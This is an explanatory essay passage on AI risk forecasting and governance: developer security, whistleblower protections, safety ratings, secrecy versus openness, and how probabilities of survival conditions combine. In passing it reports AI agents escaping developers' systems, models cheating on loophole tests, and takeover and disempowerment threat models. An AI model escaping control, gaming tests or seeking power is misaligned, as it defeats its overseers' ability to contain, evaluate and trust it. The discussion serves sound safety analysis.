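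RAND's security levels concern defense against human attackers. The incidents of 2026 added the problem of AI agents escaping a developer's systems, which might take secrets with them. A developer could therefore reach level 4 against foreign spies and still fail Soares's condition that the technology not leak.

### Staff who leave

OpenAI has repeatedly lost senior people who then became competitors. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. California law makes agreements not to join a competitor unenforceable, so a developer there can forbid departing employees to take documents but can't stop them from using their skills at a competitor.

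By Soares's criteria, the split that created Anthropic was close to the worst case. The people who cared most about safety left OpenAI, then the leading developer, and within a few years their new company was competing with it at the frontier. Neither company now has the long lead that a single developer might have had.

The case for leaving is that a careful team inside a company it doesn't trust may achieve nothing by staying. Anthropic published a policy on dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its own a few months later. Anthropic's founders may well have both improved the whole industry's standards and made the race harder to slow down by leaving OpenAI. Whether the split did more good than harm depends a lot on whether OpenAI would have used a longer lead for safety, and its record before 2026 gives little reason to think it would have.

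### Standing and protection for people who object

Soares wants people who notice warning signs to have a lot of standing among their colleagues. Resignations in protest suggest that some of them don't, though people can also resign after fairly losing a disagreement.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a public letter that the organisation constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He named no decisions, so outsiders can learn little from the letter. Jan Leike's 2024 complaint about computing power at OpenAI was more useful because others could check it. Both men lost their influence inside their companies by leaving.

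For years, OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused in 2024, when his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them.

California's SB 53 now bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager who can deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the law mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on weaker general protections. The law also doesn't protect someone who goes directly to a newspaper.

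Personal wealth can also make it easier for employees to object or resign. Anthropic let staff other than the founders sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading. The remaining shares, at least 90%, still give them a reason not to damage the share price.

All these protections assume that people do the work. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak worries about governments that replace officials with AI systems that never leak, blow the whistle or resign. A developer that automates its own research could also lose the check that comes from employees being able to do these things. In 2023, OpenAI employees' threat to leave decided who ran the company, but such a threat would have much less force at a company that could carry on without them.

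### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, publishes the best-known comparison of developers, the AI Safety Index, and released the newest edition in July 2026. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that seven independent experts graded nine companies and put Anthropic first in five of six domains. The industry did very badly on existential safety, the domain closest to the subject of Soares's list, and companies had reversed earlier red lines. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported the same week that a third-party review had found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols.

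The panel also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a girls' school in Iran. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system. If the head of the top-rated company can't find out what a customer did with its model, the company's commitment to the common good is hard to enforce.

Ranking first in the index therefore means that a company is better than its competitors, not that it is adequate by Yudkowsky's standards. The institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI, which might influence its choice of questions, though the experts give the grades. The grades also depend largely on what companies disclose, so a company with good documents and poor internal discipline could do well.

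Tests of the models avoid this problem, but they measure only how the models behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from the startup Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on 0.8% of the tests for exploiting loopholes, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers clearly differ a lot in how well they train away this behaviour, but a model's good behaviour doesn't show who could steal it or who commands the company.

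Even these ratings aren't fully independent of the industry. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter has served on OpenAI's board and chaired the safety committee that can stop OpenAI's releases. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but the connection is still relevant when an OpenAI model ranks first.

### Secrecy against openness

A project that met Yudkowsky's standards for secrecy would be very hard for outsiders to check. They would have to trust its leaders to be as competent and well-meaning as his other standards require.

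He accepts this because he thinks the alternative is worse. He blames Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, for making openness fashionable and starting an arms race at a time when Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was trying to build the kind of lead an adequate project needs. A published method helps careless developers as much as careful ones, and nobody can take it back.

One argument for openness is that outsiders catch mistakes. A reader of Yudkowsky's document objected that secrecy leads to groupthink, and that every additional person who understands a plan might notice that it is about to go badly wrong. Barak similarly argues that AI that only developers or security agencies use is less exposed to attackers, but that its failures can go unnoticed for longer than those of a product with millions of users.

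The other argument is that a small group with exclusive access to the best AI could use it against everyone else, and secrecy would hide the preparations. Barak doesn't want to rely on the AI to refuse. A model in a closed facility has too little information about the outside world to detect whether it is helping with a coup, and he thinks it would be undemocratic to let an AI decide when to leak state secrets. He would rather give courts, legislatures and journalists strong AI of their own. An AI monitor could read far more secret material than a human inspector, report only what its rules allow, and then have its memory erased. This works only if the developer under inspection doesn't control the monitor.

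Openness can also distort research. The AI Futures Project supports nearly complete research transparency under an agreement between states, but concedes that companies unable to hide their results might avoid experiments that could embarrass them.

Developers are currently neither very open nor very secure. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score in an academic transparency index fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025. Part of the drop may come from new criteria and newly included companies, but the researchers also found that developers disclosed less about training data, computing power and the effects of their models. A capable foreign agency could probably still steal the information that developers no longer publish.

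The two sides disagree less about model weights. Many supporters of open research want developers to guard the weights closely, although companies that release open-weight models don't. It is harder to decide how to handle training methods, and safety evidence that can't be published without revealing them.

In a rough model, the choice between secrecy and openness depends on two probabilities. Let t be the chance that a developer finishes its alignment work in time, and c the chance that the finished work has no overlooked fatal flaw. The developer succeeds with probability t × c. Secrecy should raise t, and openness should raise c. For example, if t = 40% and c = 50% under secrecy, the chance of success is 20%, compared with 21% if t = 30% and c = 70% under openness. When the results are this close, a small error in estimating t or c could reverse the choice.

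Both effects are at least partly measurable. Researchers could compare how quickly rivals match a developer's published methods with how quickly they match its secret ones. If the difference is only a few weeks, secrecy gains the developer little time. The embedded evaluators could count the serious faults they find that the company's own staff had missed. If a few outsiders bound by confidentiality find most of the faults that a larger public would, a developer can keep its methods secret without giving up much of c.

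Evaluators invited to work inside a company can warn the public, but they can't stop leaders determined to misuse what they have built. The case for letting a developer work in secret is much weaker if nobody outside its leadership can overrule the chief executive.

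## How the conditions combine into one probability

Soares's argument is about the chance that all five of his conditions hold at once: a deployment strategy that works, enough time to carry it out, governments that don't get in the way, alignment work that shapes the system, and an organisation able to coordinate all this. If each condition had a 60% chance of holding, to use an invented figure, the chance that they all hold could be anything from 0 to 60%, depending on how they are related.

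### Five conditions at 60% each

If the conditions are independent, so that one of them holding tells us nothing about the others, the chance that all five hold is

0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8%

They probably aren't independent. A world with capable institutions would be likely to have better AI laws, better-run companies and better research, so competence would be a common cause of all five conditions. Say there is a 30% chance that the world is competent in this sense. Each condition then holds with probability 95%, and in the less competent world with probability 45%. A single condition is still 60% likely, because

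0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.6

but the chance that all five hold is now

0.3 × 0.95⁵ + 0.7 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 24.5%

This is about three times the earlier result, and nearly all of it comes from the competent world. Each condition that comes true is a good reason to become more confident, because it raises the probability that the world is competent. The first condition has a 60% chance, and the next four, each given the successes before it, have chances of 69%, 78%, 85% and 90%.

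If each of the five conditions has a 60% chance of holding, and we assume nothing about how they are related, the chance that all five hold can be anywhere from zero to 60%. It reaches 60% if the conditions always hold or fail together. It can be zero because the five 40% chances of failure add up to more than 100%, which leaves room for at least one condition to fail in every case. In practice, meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. For example, a developer's secrecy can protect its lead but keep outsiders from finding its mistakes.

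A developer or government may also have a substitute for a condition that fails. Suppose each condition has its own independent substitute that works half the time. Each is then met with probability

1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

and all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

| Assumption | Chance that each is met | Chance that all five are met |
|---|---|---|
| Independent conditions | 60% | 7.8% |
| Common cause | 60% | 24.5% |
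| Independent conditions with substitutes | 80% | 33% |
| Common cause with substitutes | 80% | 40% |
| Conditions that always hold or fail together | 60% | 60% |

A substitute adds nothing if it fails for the same reason as the original. For example, if a government ignores a warning because it doesn't believe in the danger, a second plan that requires the same government to believe in the danger will also fail.

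### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the chances of several steps has misled good forecasters. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, describes how, in August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican presidential candidate. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures for the last two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

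A low estimate at the start may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The more likely mistake was to leave the last two stages at 50% even for a world in which Trump had passed the first four. A candidate who gets that far is probably stronger than he looked. The correct rule takes this into account:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps always gives the probability that they all happen, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps happening. People go wrong when they use unconditional probabilities instead, or when they count a step as necessary although there is a way around it.

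They also avoid numbers close to 0 or 100%, which matters a lot when the list of conditions is long. Someone who splits a claim into 24 parts and gives each a 95% chance gets 29% for the whole. To get 90%, they would have to give each part 99.6%, which would seem too confident to anyone who has read about overconfidence. Splitting claims in this way can make almost any claim look unlikely, including claims that turn out to be true.

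Yudkowsky goes too far when he concludes that nobody should use the method at all and calls it "a doomed methodology". One of his examples was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that doctors could one day revive people who had been frozen after death. Kaufman defends the estimate in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He wanted cryonics to work, and before he did the calculation he decided how likely success would have to be for him to sign up. He thinks listing the steps makes people consider each one and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to be too optimistic about one's plans.

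Carlsmith says in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that people who don't break a claim into parts may overlook how many separate things it requires. Multiplying the steps' probabilities can still be useful if forecasters estimate each one assuming the earlier steps have happened, and compare the result with an estimate reached another way.

### Incompetence as the common cause

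Soares expected readers to accuse him of the same fallacy in reverse, since he lists many things that have to go right and concludes that survival is unlikely. He answers that the conditions are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate chances. His estimate can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence, however many problems he adds to the list.

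If sixteen conditions are independent and each has a 60% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 0.03%. In the model with a common cause, it is about 13%. If a competent world were certain to meet every condition, the chance would never fall below about 30%, however many conditions were added.

This helps Soares's critics only if a competent world is fairly likely, and he thinks it isn't. If its chance is 5% instead of 30%, with everything else unchanged, each condition holds with probability 47.5%, but all five hold with probability 5.6%. In this model, the chance of success is roughly three quarters of the chance that the world is competent, plus two percentage points. Soares similarly says that the only thing he can think of that would defeat his whole argument is humanity rapidly becoming much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

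He also suspects that people assume competence in the fields they know least. Technical researchers know that alignment is in a bad state but assume that policy experts have policy under control, while policy experts assume the reverse. A reader who finds each condition fairly likely may therefore be too optimistic about the conditions outside their own field.

However, "general competence" may not be one thing. The American government handled Covid testing badly in 2020 but vaccines very well. If competence varies from task to task, the conditions are closer to independent, because meeting one is weaker evidence that the others will be met. For a given probability of each condition, this would make it less likely that they all hold.

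Carlsmith doubts that competence connects everything on the list. Whether alignment is technically easy, for example, has little to do with how well governments respond. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he says the best candidate for a common factor is something like "Eliezer is right about stuff". If Yudkowsky's picture of AI is correct, every condition becomes necessary and hard to meet, but if it is wrong, much of the list may be unnecessary. Someone who gives that picture a 50% chance of being right, with a 5% chance of survival if it is right and 90% if it is wrong, gets an overall survival chance of 47.5%, which hardly depends on the details of the list.

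### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report estimates the probability of catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones being true. It concerns AI systems that are very capable, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Soares, who instead lists the steps that lead away from catastrophe, later made his own quick estimates for the same six premises.

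| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 95% |
| The problem grows until humanity is disempowered | 40% | 95% |
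| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 69%** |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. At least one of his original numbers also looks low at the end of 2026, because AI has advanced quickly. If the first premise were certain, his other 2021 figures would give a risk of about 8%.

Soares criticised the method as well as the numbers. People who try to look reasonably uncertain at every step give each one a probability near 50%, so n steps produce an answer near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, so Soares worried that it came mostly from the format. He noticed the effect in his own estimates when a three-premise version of the argument gave him 77% instead of 69%, although his beliefs were the same.

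Carlsmith replied that some of the steps are separate. AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a serious problem, and people have to fail to solve it, and a reasonable person can be unsure about each of these for different reasons. His three-premise version also came to about 5%. This is some evidence that the number of steps didn't determine his answer, although he may have chosen the figures in the short version to match the long one.

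The table suggests that Carlsmith and Soares disagree mostly about how likely the premises are, rather than about method. Soares used Carlsmith's six steps and still reached a risk 13 times as high. Two premises, the difficulty of alignment and whether a failure would grow until humanity lost control, together contribute a factor of more than five to that difference. The format could have led Carlsmith to choose moderate numbers for these premises, as Soares suspects, but a different format wouldn't settle how hard alignment is.

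Superforecasters who later went through Carlsmith's premises arrived at only 1%. They put the chance of growth to full disempowerment at 5%, compared with his 40%, and the chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 40%, compared with his 95%. Carlsmith moved a little towards their view.

### What to list as a step

The estimated risk can depend entirely on whether a forecaster lists the steps needed for catastrophe or the steps needed for survival. Suppose a forecaster who knows very little lists six steps and gives each a 50% chance. The risk of catastrophe is 1.6% if all six steps are needed for catastrophe, but 98.4% if all six are needed for survival.

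Carlsmith also wrote a "positive" version of his argument, in which humanity survives if any one of his premises is false. Soares pointed out that this doesn't help, because the calculation is the same. He wanted Carlsmith to consider a list of things that survival *requires*. His small example gives a 50% chance of having 20 years to prepare, a 75% chance that alignment is fairly easy and a 60% chance of a competent research culture, so the chance that all three hold is 22.5%. Soares said these weren't his real numbers.

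Carlsmith answered that survival probably doesn't require all three. A mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, for instance, and people might survive even if AI came within 20 years. If there is a 20% chance of surviving when something on the list is missing, and survival is certain when nothing is, the total becomes

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2 = 38%

So a fairly small chance of a safe transition when some conditions aren't met can raise the overall probability a lot. This chance matters more as the list of conditions grows, because meeting all of them becomes very unlikely.

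A forecaster can list the conditions for catastrophe and the conditions for survival, then check whether the two probabilities add up to 100%. If the first list gives a 5% chance of catastrophe and the second a 22.5% chance of survival, 72.5% of the probability is unaccounted for. Either some condition listed as necessary must be optional, or some of the estimates must be too low. Soares considers this comparison the difficult part of the work, and it is a better test than arguing about which list is the natural one.

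The probability also depends on the end date. Carlsmith's calculation stops in 2070, so it counts a world that is still in danger that year as a success, which is part of the worry in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Besides their 1% estimate, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it came by then, a 6% chance that AGI escaping human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice their 1% estimate, and some of the increase must come from the additional 130 years.

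Both lists also rest on assumptions that are easy to leave out. Carlsmith's fourth premise relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power because power is useful for nearly any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of this claim establishes it in the strong form that the case for existential risk needs. Such a gap is a reason to give the premise a lower probability, though it doesn't show that the claim is false.

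If this doubt halves Carlsmith's 65%, it also halves his estimate of the overall risk. In Soares's calculation, the same doubt has to appear as a chance that humanity survives without meeting the conditions. Someone who gives that a 30% chance can't put the risk above 70%, however unlikely the conditions are to be met.

### Strong success in one place

Lintz's points system allows for such alternatives. He describes three levels for each of his pillars (alignment, deployment decisions and coordination):

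- **Strong success** largely removes the need for success elsewhere. An example is an alignment method that is available to everyone and has no clear drawbacks.
- **Partial success** has to be matched by partial success on the other pillars. For instance, researchers might find a solution a few months or years after somebody could first have deployed AGI.
- **Failure** means that only a strong success on another pillar can save the situation.

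An example with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. Each pillar independently has a 10% chance of strong success, a 50% chance of partial success and a 40% chance of failure. If humanity needed at least partial success on every pillar, its chance would be 0.6³, or 21.6%. Under Lintz's rules, one strong success or three partial ones are enough. The chance of at least one strong success is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, and the chance of three partial ones is 0.5³ = 12.5%, for a total of 39.6%.

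This is slightly too generous, because no pillar can be at zero in Lintz's model. Assuming the pillars are independent is also too simple, because progress on one can lead to progress on another, as in his example of reading an AI's mind.

In several of Lintz's scenarios, by contrast, one bad failure undoes good work elsewhere. In one, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies form a coalition that is far ahead of its rivals and has leaders who can recognise a real alignment solution. The American government breaks it up under antitrust law, and one of the companies then deploys its AGI early because it fears the others will. In another scenario, though, strong success on deployment decisions is enough. The United States and China can't agree on anything, but both understand the danger so well that neither deploys AGI for 50 years, until emulated human minds solve the alignment problem.

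The points are only illustrative, and Lintz suspects that the model would break down under closer study because the pillars are so interdependent. Unlike a plain product, though, the model captures the idea that a developer that can't improve every condition may do better to aim for an outstanding result on one of them.

### Plans with alternatives at every step

Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, distinguishes plans that follow one path in depth from plans that prepare several paths at once. The best company plan he knows of, Google DeepMind's plan of April 2025, is mostly of the first kind. He counts eight conditions that it depends on, and says there are many more:

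- AI capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
- Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
- Google or somebody else can tell accurately which level of capability is dangerous.
- Tests bring out dangerous capabilities if a model has them.
- Developers can align the AI that helps with alignment research, or can easily spot its misalignment, or can manage without aligning it because people can oversee it well enough.
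- Google uses enough of its computing power to speed up alignment research instead of something more profitable.
- An AI that is useful enough to solve alignment isn't itself an existential threat.
- AI that is strong but not superintelligent can solve alignment at all.

Dickens says the whole plan fails if any one of the eight conditions is false. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, they would all hold with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. But this reasoning is a little too pessimistic. The first two conditions overlap, since capabilities that grow predictably leave more time to respond. The fifth already contains three alternatives, which Dickens notes with approval. The plan also has a second line of defence in case a model turns out to be misaligned.

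The first condition is also weaker than it may sound. In the discussion of *On Google's Safety Plan*, somebody who appears to be one of the plan's co-authors responded to the objection that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already been sudden jumps. They said the plan should cope with even larger jumps, because a release that looks sudden to users can look continuous to its developer. They conceded that continuous progress can still be very fast, and that the assumption of continuity could be wrong. The critic argued that a safety case shouldn't depend on an assumption that is merely reasonable.

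Dickens would prefer a plan in which action X works under condition A, action Y works under condition B even if A is false, and action Z works under condition C even if both are false. If each condition has an independent 60% chance, at least one of the actions works with probability

1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%

A plan that needed all three conditions would have a 21.6% chance of succeeding. Dickens thinks the first branches matter most because most of the probability lies there. He considers Barnett and Scher's four scenarios the broadest plan anyone has published. He wants companies to say what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and he wants governments to require separate plans for different possible futures, such as slow and fast AI progress.

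Even measures that are unlikely to work can be worth adding if they take few resources and don't interfere with anything else. One reader suggested publishing many stories about well-behaved AI and giving them extra weight in training, in the hope that models would imitate the characters. The reader didn't expect a large effect, but thought that many such measures together might have one. If ten independent measures each had a 3% chance of working, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one would work.

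These calculations usually overstate the value of alternatives, because a single event can defeat all of them. Another reader of Dickens's post considered a 16-hour training run that turns an ordinary model into a vastly superhuman one without warning. No plan that reacts to trouble would help in that case, though the reader thinks such a jump would contradict what researchers know about how models improve.

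Pursuing one alternative can also limit the others. A government can't both race to superintelligence and halt development, and a company that uses its lead on one approach has less time for the next. A fallback is useful only if people find out early enough that the first plan has failed. If they mistake a misaligned system for an aligned one, they won't look for the fallback.

### Muddling through

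Karnofsky's "Success without dignity" (2023) takes a more hopeful view. The title refers to Yudkowsky's suggestion that people who expected to lose could at least try to die with dignity. Karnofsky argues that humanity has a meaningful chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the people who now worry about one gain no more influence and make no surprising discoveries. He still thinks a meaningful chance is far from good enough.

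The hope depends partly on luck. Karnofsky thinks that aligning the first systems roughly as capable as people could plausibly be easy or fiendishly hard. If it is easy enough, careful developers can use these systems as Magma does in his earlier scenario, and a small advantage could grow.

Karnofsky prefers to think of a playbook, in which each measure helps a little if it goes somewhat well and a lot if it goes very well, so people don't need a plan in which every step must succeed. His main measures are alignment research, standards with monitoring, information security, and successful but careful AI companies. He considers the last the riskiest, and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

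The mathematics is different too. If the risk starts at 50% and each of four measures removes a fifth of what remains, it falls to

0.5 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 20%

If one of the measures fails completely, the risk is about 26%, so the other three are still worth the effort. Under Soares's conditions, by contrast, meeting only three of the four may achieve nothing.

Karnofsky's picture fits the events of 2026 fairly well so far. Developers made serious mistakes, repaired them after incidents and carried on. But this may only mean that no system was yet able to cause a catastrophe. Fixing problems after they have done some damage doesn't show that a company can prevent the first fatal one. Muddling through works if danger increases gradually enough for partial measures to keep up, but Soares expects it to increase too suddenly.

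### Published estimates of the overall risk

Many people have reduced these conditions to a single probability, often called p(doom). Alexander wrote in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that he had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He was discussing a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), in which superforecasters and experts on particular risks made predictions up to 2100. FRI later brought together people who were worried about AI and people who weren't, and reported on their debates in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*.

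The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), have given their own well-known estimates.

| Year | Who | Estimate | Of what | Deadline or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | A co-author of Plan A | 80% | Not getting a great future | No slowdown of AI development |
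| 2025 | Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | None stated |
| 2024 | Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Within 30 years |
| 2024 | Kokotajlo | 70% | AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity | None stated |
| 2024 | FRI's debates | 20% (worried group), 0.12% (sceptical group) | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts survey | 5% (median) | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | None stated |
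| 2023 | Alexander | 33% | Extinction from AI | None stated |
| 2022 | FRI's tournament | 2.1% (superforecasters), 12% (AI experts) | AI killing more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 |
| 2022 | Soares | Over 90% | Ruin from misaligned AI, without misuse | In our lifetimes |
| 2022 | Carlsmith | Over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 |
| 2020 | Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Within 100 years; allows for people taking the risk more seriously |

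An average of these numbers would mean very little, because they aren't estimates of the same event. AI could kill a tenth of humanity without causing extinction, and could take control from people permanently without killing anyone. Even careful writers confuse such events. Alexander compares the tournament's figures for extinction by 2100 with Ord's 16% for all risks together, and he describes Ord's figure as extinction by 2100 too. Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe in the hundred years from 2020, including a permanent collapse of civilisation that leaves survivors.

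The deadline alone can change an estimate greatly. The tournament's superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe a 0.01% chance by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.1% by 2100. In FRI's debates, the worried and sceptical groups disagreed less when they looked further ahead, so part of the large gap in the table comes from disagreement about when a disaster might happen.

Some of the numbers also depend on assumptions about how people will act. The Plan A co-author's 80% would fall to 5% after ten well-executed years of Plan A. Ord's estimate already includes the response people are likely to make, so it can't be compared directly with an estimate of what happens if nobody responds. If people use a low estimate that includes their response as a reason to do nothing, they remove one of the reasons it was low.

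The estimates are also not independent. Many of the people in the table have read and responded to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody can check their accuracy on this question before it is too late, and there is little evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to technical fields or to events many decades away.

Even for a single event and deadline, the result depends on the averaging method. The ordinary average of FRI's 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds, which forecasters often prefer, gives 1.7%. Neither number matches what anyone in the two groups believed. Each group had its own view of how AI would develop, and nobody has reason to accept a compromise between the two.

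The two groups also differed on much of the evidence that would persuade them. The questions most likely to change the worried group's minds were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about the development of lethal technologies and about AI systems visibly seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI capabilities, though often debated, wasn't a strong crux for either group.
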